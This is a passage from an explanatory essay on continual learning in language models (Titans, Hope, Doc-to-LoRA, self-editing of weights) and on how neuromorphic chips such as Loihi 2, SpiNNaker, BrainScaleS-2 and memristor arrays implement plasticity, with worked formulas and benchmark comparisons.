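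Behrouz and colleagues built models with 170 million to 760 million parameters. They trained the largest on 30 billion tokens, and it averaged 52.5% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size. The advantage was larger in tests of finding one fact hidden in a long, irrelevant text. In one 16,000-token test, Titans found the fact 95% of the time, while three other recurrent designs never found it. A small Titans model also beat GPT-4 on a benchmark that requires reasoning about facts scattered through very long documents, but only the Titans model had been trained on that benchmark.

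Graphics processors work fastest on large matrix multiplications, and updating the memory after every token would leave much of their capacity idle. Behrouz and colleagues therefore compute the slopes for a whole chunk of tokens at once, using the memory's weights from before the chunk. A chip that could update its weights efficiently after every token would not need this approximation, though nobody has shown that the approximation reduces accuracy much.

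*Titans Revisited* (2025) reported less encouraging results from a reimplementation. It confirmed that the memory recovers some of the information a model loses when it processes text in chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the model stayed frozen was not enough for meaningful learning during use. If that holds for larger models, developers could not make an existing model learn during use just by attaching such a memory.

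The memory also lasts only as long as the context, which is why *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classifies this kind of updating as a form of in-context learning. By the standard of premise 2, Titans changes its weights without adapting lastingly. Software could save the memory's weights at the end of a session and reload them for the next, but the provider would then have to keep separate weights for every user.

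### Hope and its different rates of change

*Nested Learning* proposes a more ambitious design called Hope. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feedforward block, which holds much of what the model learned in training. Attention responds to every new token, while the feedforward blocks never change during use. Behrouz and colleagues see these as two extremes and add a chain of blocks that change at different rates in between. They take this idea partly from the fast and slow rhythms of brain activity.

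For example, one block might update every 8 tokens and another every 32. Each block adds up its proposed weight changes over its interval and applies them together at the end. The faster block picks up new information quickly but soon overwrites it. The slower block may still hold that information, and training links the blocks so that some of it can return to the faster one. Hope also extends the Titans memory by letting the connections that produce the keys, the values and the learning and forgetting rates change during use as well.

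The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0% on the same kinds of language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. Removing the chain of blocks lowered Hope's average by less than one point, so the chain contributed little to the score. Transformers remained better at recalling details from a text, with the transformer scoring 67.3% on one recall test and Hope 41.9%.

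Behrouz and colleagues tested continual learning on two existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion parameters. They made the models' feedforward blocks update at different rates and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted texts into categories that arrived in stages, such as the 77 kinds of request from a bank's customers. They did better than unmodified models using in-context learning and better than an older method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks.

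In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their context. An ordinary model managed each language separately but did far worse when it learned them one after the other. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, learned them in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's scores on the separate languages. This is good evidence that blocks that update at different rates reduce interference within a stream of text, but it does not show that a model could keep adding skills for months.

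Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited capacity has to discard something to make room. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods probably just make a model "forget a little bit less". The roboticist Chris Paxton thought that Hope, at its published sizes, was far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks.

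### Adding documents and corrections to the weights

Titans and Hope change the model's architecture. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is less invasive, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. If a layer has a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix of weights, or 16 million, LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,000. Together these have 64,000 weights, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

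Training an adapter normally takes many rounds of backpropagation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a second network of 309 million parameters, which takes a document as input and produces an adapter for it in a single pass. The second network learned in training to produce adapters that make the language model answer as if the document were in its context. With the adapter, the language model can answer questions about the document without the document in its context.

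In a test of reading comprehension, a model with 2 billion parameters that used an adapter instead of having the passage in its prompt reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage. Producing the adapter took less than a second, while training one in the standard way took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. The method also works on texts longer than the model's context window of 8,000 tokens. With an adapter, the model could retrieve a number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens almost perfectly.

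Software can save an adapter and load it again a month later, so *Doc-to-LoRA* meets the standard for lasting adaptation on ordinary hardware, at least for facts from a document. It does not show that a model could build up a skill by combining hundreds of adapters.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights without any training algorithm. They gave the model its graded answers to practice math problems. It worked in a programming environment that let it inspect and change its weights but blocked every tool for ordinary training. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times to compare its answers with and without an edit. The software then tested the edit once on reserved problems, and the model decided whether to submit it.

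The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Among smaller models from the same family, the one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 billion and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and stopped solving problems altogether.

The successful edit added 0.5 to one type of weight throughout the model, and fewer answers then ran past the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from the model finishing answers it could already work out, and there is no sign that it learned new mathematics. Each session also began from the original weights, so the experiment does not show one improvement building on another.

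Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself, in which they had replaced part of one weight matrix with noise. The copy solved none of the test problems. The model located the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It also adjusted 19 healthy matrices, and without those changes accuracy would have reached 55%.

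### What deployed models do

Some people in the industry expected faster progress. Transformer reported at the start of 2026 that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" that year. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described a language model as "trained once, frozen and deployed", and there was no public sign that a leading developer had released one that updates its weights from use.

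Developers periodically retrain these models and release new versions, whose training data may include conversations with earlier ones. A user's correction cannot change the weights of the version in use. At most, it might influence a later version, which the developer trains separately, tests and freezes again before release. On its Vertex AI platform, Google lets customers train their own weights for its Gemini models, in the form of LoRA adapters. But this training also happens separately, so the adapters do not learn from the conversations in which they are used.

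Social media feeds come closer to learning during use. They adjust in real time to what people look at, and Transformer counts them as a partial example of continual learning. They run on ordinary hardware. Their task is narrow, and the feedback is immediate because a person either watches a video or scrolls past it.

### Why developers still freeze the weights

Forgetting is the best-known reason, and loss of plasticity is another. Both depend mainly on the learning rule and on how a network shares its weights among tasks. A new chip would help only if it made a better rule practical, such as one that is too slow on current processors.

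The extra memory and data transfer needed to give each user separate weights are a more promising reason for new hardware. A provider normally serves many users in one batch, so the processor reads each weight from memory once and applies it to everyone's request. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights of two bytes each, or 20 gigabytes, and serves 50 users at a time. The processor reads 20 gigabytes to produce the next token for all 50. If each user had a separate copy of the weights, the hardware would have to store and read 1,000 gigabytes to do the same work.

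Adapters greatly reduce the memory needed for separate weights. At 0.4% of the model's size, an adapter would take up 80 megabytes per user, or 4 gigabytes for all 50. Providers already store more than 80 megabytes for some users, because a long context also needs its own memory. In a test by Charakorn and colleagues, a text of 128,000 tokens took up more than 12 gigabytes when the model read it directly and less than 50 megabytes as an adapter. The memory needed for separate weights therefore depends mostly on how many of them change. Computing the changes also takes memory, and standard training of an adapter on long documents needed up to 79 gigabytes.

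Chips that store weights beside the circuits that use them could reduce the resources needed to run separate weights for each user, since much of those resources go to moving weights. The advantage would be clearest in a robot or a phone, which has only one user and so no batch to share the weights. In a data centre, such chips would have to compete with a system that reads the weights once to serve 50 people. This advantage is separate from any energy the chips save per update.

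Poor feedback is harder to fix. A model needs some indication of what it should have done, which most conversations do not provide and no chip can supply. In the successful experiments, researchers supplied it in advance. Dohare and colleagues used labelled pictures, and Fan and colleagues gave their model graded answers. Titans needs no labels because it stores whatever is surprising, but a surprising statement may be false. Liu told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, which nobody had yet demonstrated. Models may not learn this well from ordinary training data either, since books and web pages seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving.

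The remaining reason is testing. Choi points out that earlier safety tests may not be valid for a model that keeps learning, and Liu warned that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Fan and colleagues suggest checking every edit on problems set aside for testing and keeping it in a form that people can read and undo. They also want a person to approve each new version before use. Developers could adopt these checks on the processors they already have, and would need them just as much if the model learned on a neuromorphic chip.

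## How neuromorphic chips reproduce plasticity

Premise 5 is that neuromorphic chips supply the missing plasticity. To learn, a chip needs a place to store each weight, a record of which neurons were recently active, and a circuit or program that uses this record to update the weight. In Scallan's (2026) interview *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, the Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes says that keeping information close to where a system uses it, instead of in separate memory chips, saves a lot of energy but limits which algorithms the system can run. This limit favours local learning rules, because a small circuit beside a weight can access few other signals.

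### From Mead's circuits to Loihi

Carver Mead's original aim was efficiency. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology built analog circuits that imitated the retina and the inner ear. These circuits used the physics of their transistors to do calculations that a digital computer would carry out step by step.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, made plasticity an explicit aim in 2008 with its SyNAPSE programme (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). The goal was a computer similar in form and function to a mammal's brain. By 2011 DARPA had committed more than $75 million to two teams, led by IBM and by HRL Laboratories. The first phase produced tiny electronic synapses that changed strength in a way that resembled Hebb's rule. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme followed in 2017 and aimed at systems that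 would keep learning while in use. It focused more on algorithms and the biology behind them than on chips. Both programmes have ended.

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, supported two machines, largely as tools for simulating brains. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, reached a million processor cores in 2018, and a second-generation machine began operating in Dresden in 2025. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, uses analog circuits that typically run a thousand times faster than real neurons. Outside researchers can use its second generation, BrainScaleS-2, through EBRAINS, an online service that grew out of the project.

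Intel announced its Loihi chip in 2017 and Loihi 2 in 2021. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes the goal as a computer architecture suited to the full range of information processing that brains perform. It also acknowledges that Loihi has no external memory, so larger networks need more chips, and that research groups often duplicate one another's software. Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with a total of 1.15 billion neurons in a case the size of a microwave oven.

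Loihi 2 was still a research chip in 2026, and Intel expected to move from prototypes to products "over the coming years". In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first system on the chip to learn continually from each example as it arrives. The paper's latest version dates from October 2026, five years after the chip's release.

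### Brain-inspired chips that do not learn

The best-known product of SyNAPSE is IBM's 2014 chip TrueNorth. Although the programme's name includes the word "plastic", the chip runs weights trained elsewhere. It has a million neurons and 256 million synapses spread over 4,096 cores, and it uses about 70 milliwatts. Each core has its own memory, and the neurons communicate by spikes.

IBM's 2023 NorthPole chip also runs networks that engineers trained elsewhere. It places memory among its 256 cores and uses about one twenty-fifth as much energy to recognise images as a graphics processor made with the same manufacturing technology. This efficiency is not evidence for premise 5, because neither using spikes nor placing memory beside the processor makes a chip plastic.

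Leaving out learning also makes a chip simpler. TrueNorth only has to read its weights during use, while a chip that learns must also write new weights, track recent activity and include circuits that compute the changes.

### Spike timing, traces and the third factor

Most chips with on-chip learning can run some version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the order of two neurons' spikes determines whether their synapse strengthens or weakens. As *Supervised learning of spatial features with STDP and homeostasis* (2023) explains, the size of the change generally falls off exponentially as the gap between the two spikes grows. In its simplest form, the rule is:

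Δ*w* = *A* × e^(−*d*/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δ*w* = −*A* × e^(−*d*/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

Here Δ*w* is the change in the weight, *d* is the gap between the spikes, *A* is the largest possible change, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the effect fades. Many models use different values of *A* and τ for strengthening and weakening.

Suppose *A* is 0.01 and τ is 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the weight rises by 0.01 × e^(−10/20), or about 0.006. With a gap of 40 milliseconds, it rises by about 0.001. If the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the sending one, the weight falls by about 0.006. In this model, the 60 or so pairings of a typical laboratory experiment would change the weight by a total of about 0.36 if each had a 10-millisecond gap in the same order.

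A chip does not need to store the time of every spike to apply the rule. It can keep a trace for each neuron, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays. If the sending neuron's trace jumps to 1 and decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, it has fallen to 0.61 after 10 milliseconds. When the receiving neuron fires at that moment, the chip multiplies the trace by 0.01 and again gets about 0.006. *Brian2Loihi* (2021), which describes a software emulator of the first Loihi chip, writes the whole rule in one line:

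Δ*w* = *x*₁*y*₀ − *y*₁*x*₀

The traces of the sending and receiving neurons are *x*₁ and *y*₁. The terms *x*₀ and *y*₀ are 1 when the corresponding neuron fires and 0 otherwise. The first product therefore strengthens the synapse when the receiving neuron fires, and the second weakens it when the sending neuron fires.

In a three-factor rule, the third signal, *M*, multiplies what remains of the temporary flag that the spike pair left at the synapse. Theorists call this flag an eligibility trace. The change in the weight is:

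Δ*w* = *M* × *E* × e^(−*s*/τₑ)

*E* is the initial size of the flag, *s* is the time since the spike pair, and τₑ is the flag's own, much longer time constant. Suppose the pair in the example leaves a flag of 0.006 that decays with a time constant of one second. If a reward signal of 1 arrives one second later, the weight rises by 0.006 × e^(−1), or about 0.002. A punishment signal of −1 would lower it by the same amount.

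The formula does not specify where the third signal comes from, and a chip that can use this signal still depends on something else to provide it. In Hajizada and colleagues' system, an ordinary computer compares the network's answer with the correct label and sends the result to the chip.

### Four places to put the learning rule

Chip designers have found several ways to carry out such rules, which differ in how much of the work happens at the synapse itself.

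| Design | How it stores a weight | What triggers a change | Possible rules | Reading the weights out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | As a small whole number beside the learning circuit | A learning phase at set intervals | Sums of products of local signals | Exact, but interrupts the cores |
| SpiNNaker | As a number in ordinary memory | Usually the next spike from the sending neuron | Anything software can compute in time | Exact |
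| BrainScaleS-2 | As a digital number that controls an analog circuit | A program that runs on a schedule | Anything the program can compute from the chip's measurements | Exact for the number, but not for its analog effect |
| Memristor array | As the resistance of a device | A strong enough voltage pulse | Simple timing rules in the device, others with added circuits | Approximate, by measurement |

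### Loihi 2: a learning engine beside the memory

Loihi 2 has up to 128 neuron cores. Each core stores the synapses that lead to its neurons in memory, beside a digital circuit called the learning engine. For each synapse, the core can store a weight, a spike delay and a tag, which is an extra number that can serve as an eligibility trace. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) credits the first Loihi with introducing this kind of programmable learning engine.

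The chip works in short time steps, delivering spikes and updating the neurons at each one. After a set number of steps, it runs a learning phase, in which the engine reads the plastic synapses and the traces of their neurons, computes the changes and writes the new weights. In Hajizada and colleagues' system, the learning phase runs every 20 steps, the time the network takes to process one example.

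Researchers can choose the learning rule, within limits. According to *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2024), both generations of Loihi require it to be a sum of products, each multiplying a constant by local quantities such as spikes and traces. The one-line rule from *Brian2Loihi* has this form. A three-factor rule includes the third signal as another factor in each product.

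The first Loihi could not send a separate third signal to each neuron. *On-chip Few-shot Learning with Surrogate Gradient Descent on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2019) notes that each core had only four reward signals, while the method it presents needed one for every neuron. On Loihi 2, each receiving neuron can have its own third signal. The signal can therefore carry the error in that neuron's output, which makes it possible to approximate backpropagation.

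Some common calculations still do not fit. Hajizada and colleagues use neurons that compete to match an input, and the competition is fair only if every neuron's list of weights has the same length, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The usual method adds part of the input to the weights and then divides all of them by their new length. But the engine handles each synapse separately and cannot compute a length that depends on all the weights. Hajizada and colleagues therefore replaced the division with a decay term that each synapse can compute alone. After a correct answer, their rule is:

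Δ*w* = α(*x* − *yw*)

where *x* is the input to the synapse, *y* is the neuron's total response and α is the learning rate. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and 0, the inputs are 0.6 and 0.8, and α is 0.1. The response is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The first weight changes by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.6 × 1) = 0, and the second by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6 × 0) = 0.08. The new weights, 1 and 0.08, have a length of 1.003. Without the decay term they would be 1.06 and 0.08, with a length of 1.063, and the neuron would gain an unfair advantage with every correct answer.

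The chip's weights also have limited precision. In the arithmetic that Hajizada and colleagues describe, a weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, and 128 steps correspond to 1. One step is therefore about 0.008, which is larger than either change in the earlier examples. Ordinary rounding would always turn the delayed reward's 0.002 into 0, so the synapse would never learn from it. The engine instead rounds at random, raising the weight by a full step a little over a quarter of the time and otherwise leaving it unchanged, so the average change over many updates is correct. *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020) reports that the first Loihi stores traces coarsely too, with seven bits, or 128 possible values.

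Learning on Loihi 2 is only partly confined to where and when something happens, a property that advocates of neuromorphic hardware often stress. Hajizada and colleagues found that updating one neuron's synapses took as long as updating every neuron's, because the learning engine still read all the plastic synapses before it set most of the changes to zero. Running the learning phase less often saved much more time.

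The weights are ordinary digital numbers, so the chip's small embedded processors can read them exactly and change them. Doing this at every update would interrupt the neuron cores and slow the chip, but copying the weights occasionally is practical.

### SpiNNaker: the rule as software

SpiNNaker has no special learning circuits. *Constructive community race* (2025) reports that each chip has up to 18 low-power ARM processor cores running at 200 megahertz, each with 64 kilobytes of local data memory. The cores belong to a family once common in mobile phones. The machine is neuromorphic because it links huge numbers of these small processors through a network designed to carry spikes, and a core can sleep when no spikes arrive.

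Each SpiNNaker core simulates a group of neurons, and the learning rule is part of its program. The weights take up too much room for local memory, so they stay in a larger memory outside the core, which fetches them only when a spike arrives from the sending neuron. The spike-timing rule should also change a weight when the receiving neuron fires, but the weight may not be in local memory then, so the software postpones the calculation.

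Suppose the sending neuron fires at 0 milliseconds, the receiving neuron at 10, and the sending neuron again at 200. At 10 milliseconds the core records that the receiving neuron has fired but does not change the weight. At 200 milliseconds it fetches the weight, adds the 0.006 from the earlier pair, and uses the new value for the spike that has just arrived. The delay does not affect the simulation, because no spike used the weight in the meantime. However, the memory still holds the old value at 100 milliseconds, and the core would never update it if the sending neuron did not fire again.

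Because the rule is software, researchers can replace it with almost any other that fits into the available memory and time. *Efficient Reward-Based Structural Plasticity on a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2019) describes a rule that uses reward to guide changes in the connections themselves. The prototype had only four cores. In every millisecond of simulated time, it updated the synapses and neurons, applied the learning rule and sent the new spikes to other cores. Memory was more restrictive in the system that *Supervised learning of spatial features with STDP and homeostasis* describes, where all the spike-timing connections to one group of neurons had to share the same rule and settings.

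Premise 5 is hard to read as a claim about a special physical ability, because SpiNNaker's cores are general-purpose processors. Any other computer could run the same learning rule on the same numbers, though perhaps more slowly or with more energy.

### BrainScaleS-2: analog neurons and a programmable processor

BrainScaleS-2 depends much more on physics. Its neurons are electrical circuits whose voltages follow roughly the same equations as the voltage across a real neuron's membrane, so the chip does not calculate the neuron's behaviour step by step. It runs at a thousand times biological speed, so a time constant of 20 milliseconds becomes 20 microseconds, and a day of neural activity takes less than a minute and a half. The chip is small, though. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) gives its size as 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, or 256 synapses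 per neuron.

The first BrainScaleS system had the spike-timing rule built into its circuits. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calls this inflexible form of plasticity the system's main shortcoming, because neuroscientists wanted to test other rules and could not change the built-in one. BrainScaleS-2 divides the work between analog circuits and digital processors. An analog circuit at each synapse measures how closely the two neurons' spikes follow each other and keeps a separate total for each firing order. Converters turn these totals into digital numbers. Two small processors on the chip then read the numbers, compute the weight changes and write the new weights into the synapses' digital memory.

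*Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, Müller and Schemmel, 2024) describes how researchers use this arrangement. They write the learning rule as a short C++ program and specify how often it should run. The program can use the spike correlations, the neurons' voltages and their firing rates, and it can change which neurons connect. But it has no access to the times of individual spikes, so a rule that needs them is currently impossible.

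The neurons keep running while the processors execute the plasticity rules. If one rule runs so long that another misses several scheduled runs, the scheduler executes only the latest of them. A slow rule therefore updates the weights less often than intended.

Spilger and colleagues use a form of homeostatic plasticity as their example. If a neuron fires below its target rate, the program raises its incoming weights by one step, and if it fires above the target, the program lowers them by one step. A rule that made smaller changes near the target would eventually need changes too small for the chip to store. The fixed step avoids this, although the firing rate may keep oscillating around the target.

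The program can record the weights as it runs, and an ordinary computer collects the records after the experiment. The recorded numbers are exact, but two analog circuits with the same stored weight can respond differently because of small manufacturing differences. Engineers reduce these differences in response by calibrating the circuits. Cramer (2021), in *Optimizing Spiking Neuromorphic Networks for Information Processing*, also reduced their effect by training networks with the chip in the loop, so that the training accounted for how that particular chip behaved.

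### Memristors: the device as the weight

A memristor is a device whose electrical resistance depends on its past current or voltage, which lets it store a weight without separate memory. Engineers arrange memristors in a grid, with one at each crossing. Each memristor's weight is its conductance, the inverse of its resistance.

For example, the trained mail filter had weights of 0.4 for an attachment and 0.6 for an unknown sender. Two memristors with these conductances, in suitable units, could compute its suspicion score. The current through each device equals its conductance multiplied by the voltage, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. If both inputs are on, at a voltage of 1 each, the output wire carries a current of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which is the score. A large grid computes many such sums at once without moving any weights. Conductance cannot be negative, so engineers usually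 represent a weight that may be negative as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

A memristor's resistance can be read at a low voltage and changed at a higher one, so the device itself can carry out a spike-timing rule. When a neuron fires, it sends a shaped pulse to its memristors. A single pulse is too weak to change their resistance, but if the neurons on both sides of a memristor fire close together, their pulses overlap and the combined voltage is high enough. The order in which the neurons fire determines whether the resistance rises or falls. For more complicated rules, circuits at the edge of the grid have to compute the change and apply the right pulses.

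In practice, memristors poorly reproduce the adjustable numbers in a learning formula. The same pulse may raise one device's conductance by 0.02 and its neighbour's by 0.04, and even a single device may respond differently from one pulse to the next. Precision is also low. If a device has 32 reliably distinguishable levels between 0 and 1, each step is about 0.03, or five times the change the spike-timing rule required. Some devices also drift from the value they were set to.

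Uneven updates are a less obvious problem. In many devices, the effect of a pulse depends on the present conductance. Suppose each strengthening pulse moves the conductance a tenth of the way to its maximum of 1, and each weakening pulse removes a tenth of its present value. A device at 0.8 rises to 0.82 after a strengthening pulse and then falls to about 0.74 after a weakening one. The two pulses should cancel, but together they lower the weight by about 0.06. A device at 0.2 rises to 0.28 and then falls to only about 0.25, which is too high. With more pairs of pulses, both devices would move towards the same value, just below 0.5. A network built from such devices would gradually lose what it had learned, even if the learning rule called for no overall change.

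Memristors also wear out, because each write slightly alters the material, and a device eventually sticks at one value. Wear matters little for a network that engineers program once, but continual learning requires frequent writes. If a device survived a million writes and received one update a second, it would last less than twelve days.

A circuit can check a memristor's conductance after each pulse and correct it, but this takes time and causes more wear. Engineers can also use each memristor as a two-state switch and combine several to store a digital number, which gives up some of the density that makes memristors attractive. Alternatively, the chip can collect small changes in conventional memory and write them to the memristor only once they add up to a full step. *Learning Continually in Silicon* (Soures, Dey and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes a design that reduces the number of writes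 in this way.

The same design uses one of the imperfections to imitate metaplasticity. A memristor responds randomly to a pulse, sometimes changing state and sometimes not. To protect an important weight, the system lowers the chance that the weight will change rather than the size of the change, which suits devices that cannot make very small changes.

### What plastic weights leave out

*Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* (Minhas, Putra and colleagues, 2025) describes neuromorphic computing as an excellent match for continual learning, because spiking networks can learn with little energy and often without labels. The spike-timing rule lets a synapse keep changing, but it does not protect earlier learning. In the earlier example, sixty pairings in which the sending neuron fires first raise the weight by 0.36, and sixty in the reverse order return it to its starting value.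 A chip that ran only this rule could therefore still forget catastrophically, even though its weights would be plastic.

Hajizada and colleagues' full rule adds some protection. Each neuron has a score that rises with every correct answer and falls with every mistake, but never below 1, and its learning rate is 1 divided by that score. A neuron with a score of 10 changes a tenth as much as a new one. Because of limits in the current software, this part of the rule ran only in simulation. On Loihi 2, the system writes each neuron's weights once and then freezes them. When it encounters something unfamiliar or makes a mistake, it assigns an unused neuron to the new example. The system therefore continues to learn by adding fixed weights, and it can do so only until it runs out of unused neurons.

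Soures and colleagues compared six chips that can train networks on the device, including Loihi, SpiNNaker 2 and a conventional AI accelerator called Wormhole. They concluded that all six support learning a single task but only partly support continual learning. A continual learner may also need memory for old examples to rehearse, the ability to add or remove connections, and saved copies of its earlier state to restore if new learning goes badly wrong. Saving these copies is routine in software but difficult in hardware. *A survey and perspective on neuromorphic continual learning systems* (2023) adds that many methods adjust the neurons' thresholds, decay rates and delays as well as the weights, so the chip has to store and update those too.

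## What learning on neuromorphic chips has achieved

Much of the research on neuromorphic continual learning never uses a neuromorphic chip. In *ENCL*, Putra, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine a local learning rule with a method that freezes part of a spiking network after each task. They report up to 65% less energy use than a method that replays old data, but they ran it all on a single Nvidia graphics processor. Such an experiment can test a learning rule but not premise 5, which is about chips. When Hajizada and colleagues reviewed earlier work, they knew of only three continual or few-shot learners on physical neuromorphic hardware, all on the first Loihi chip. Nobody had compared any of the three with continual-learning software on an ordinary low-power computer.

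### Prototypes and novelty on Loihi 2

Hajizada and colleagues' system learns to recognise objects in short video clips. A conventional network, trained in advance on ImageNet and then frozen, runs on a graphics processor and turns each video frame into 1,280 numbers, called features. A physical Loihi 2 chip receives these features and learns to tell 40 categories of object apart.

The chip stores what it learns as prototypes, which are examples of a category. A category can have several prototypes, and each is stored in the incoming weights of one neuron. When a new frame arrives, each of these neurons multiplies the frame's features by its weights and adds up the results. The features and the weights are both vectors of length 1, so the sum measures how similar they are, and a perfect match gives 1. A steady internal current then raises each neuron's voltage, so the neuron with the best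 match reaches its firing threshold first. Its spike silences the others, and its category becomes the system's answer.

If no neuron fires within a set time, a separate novelty-detector neuron fires, and the system assigns an unused neuron to the new frame. The waiting time therefore sets the lowest similarity that counts as a match.

The full learning rule extends the one in the previous section to cover mistakes as well as correct answers:

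Δ*w* = α(*rx* − |*r*|*wy*)

The only new symbol is the third factor, *r*, which is 1 for the winning neuron if its answer was right, −1 if its answer was wrong, and 0 for every other neuron.

Suppose frames have only two features, the learning rate α is 0.1, and a neuron for mugs has weights of 1 and 0. A frame with features 0.8 and 0.6 arrives, and the neuron's response is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. If this is high enough, the neuron fires and the system labels the frame a mug.

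If the object is a mug, the same rule changes the weights to 1 and 0.06, and the same frame would then produce a response of about 0.84.

If the object is a bowl, *r* is −1. The weights change by 0.1 × (−0.8 − 0.8) = −0.16 and 0.1 × (−0.6 − 0) = −0.06, so they become 0.84 and −0.06. The neuron's response to the same frame falls to about 0.64, so another neuron can win more easily next time.

Because of the vertical bars around the second *r*, a mistake shortens the prototype, and later correct answers restore its length. Without the bars, the second term would change sign after a mistake, and the new weights would be 1 and −0.06. That prototype is slightly too long, and each further mistake would lengthen it more.

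A new neuron starts with weights of 0 and a learning rate of 1, so the second term is 0 and the rule copies the features into the weights. Hajizada and colleagues ran only this part of the rule on the chip, which then freezes the weights. In the bowl example, the mug neuron would keep its weights of 1 and 0, and a new neuron for bowls would take the weights 0.8 and 0.6. The system never overwrites old prototypes, but it needs about twice as many as the full rule, which adjusts them in simulation.

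### How well it learned, and at what cost

In the first experiment, the system learned the 40 categories one after another from a single clip of each. It then classified 55.4% of test frames correctly, about the same as the established methods. Its accuracy on a category fell by an average of 13 percentage points from its peak to the end of the experiment, compared with 65 points for a network that simply kept training on each new category.

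The second experiment had 25 rounds, each with one new clip of every category. Hajizada and colleagues ran the competing methods on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. The replay method stores 800 old samples and trains on 50 of them alongside each new sample. Streaming discriminant analysis keeps a running average for each category and tracks how the features vary together, which requires a table of 1,280 by 1,280 numbers.

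| Method | Hardware | Accuracy after 25 rounds | Time per step | Energy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
| Prototypes | Jetson graphics processor | 93.0% | 1.39 ms | 9.15 mJ |
| Prototypes | Jetson central processor | 93.0% | 0.54 ms | 3.52 mJ |
| Replay | Jetson graphics processor | 90.8% | 2.41 ms | 17.04 mJ |
| Streaming discriminant analysis | Jetson graphics processor | 96.2% | 2.15 ms | 20.17 mJ |

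Each step consists of one prediction and one update. Loihi 2 used 341 times less energy than replay on the graphics processor, but both the chip and the algorithm differed. Comparing Loihi 2 with the closely matched prototype method on the Jetson better shows the chip's contribution. Loihi 2 used 183 times less energy than that method on the graphics processor and was 4.2 times faster. Compared with the same method on the Jetson's central processor, it used 70 times less energy and was only 1.6 times faster.

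Loihi 2 was also 3 percentage points less accurate than the matched method. Hajizada and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the lower similarity threshold they used on the chip. A lower threshold creates fewer prototypes, which saves time and energy, so some of the chip's efficiency came from a setting that also reduced its accuracy.

Loihi 2 used less energy even though it performed more than six times as many operations per step as the prototype method on the Jetson. Each operation used little energy because it took place beside the memory that held the weight. The Jetson's graphics processor spent most of each step on the overhead of starting a small job, and lower-precision numbers did not make it faster. Graphics processors are therefore particularly ill-suited to continual learning from one example at a time.

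For premise 5, the matched comparison is the most informative result. Loihi 2 learned new categories during use and retained most of what it had learned, but the Jetson learned the same categories in nearly the same way, and more accurately. Loihi 2 made this kind of learning much more efficient but did not enable any learning that was previously impossible.

The measurements behind this saving leave out the frozen network that extracts the features. On the Jetson's graphics processor, an efficient version of that network uses 6.7 millijoules per frame above the computer's idle power, while the prototype method's learning step uses 1.15. Even if learning used no energy, the combined total would fall by only about 15%. The measurements also leave out the communication between the chip and the computer that checks its answers.

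That computer needs the correct label for every frame, which the experiment supplied but a robot in someone's home would rarely have. Because the features are frozen, the chip can sort objects only by differences that the earlier network already detects. The system also has room for only 300 prototype neurons, each of which must be able to silence all the others. The number of connections this requires grows with the square of the number of prototypes, from 90,000 for 300 prototypes to 9 million for 3,000. Hajizada and colleagues suggest sending the signals through a single hub neuron instead.

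### Learning new actions from video

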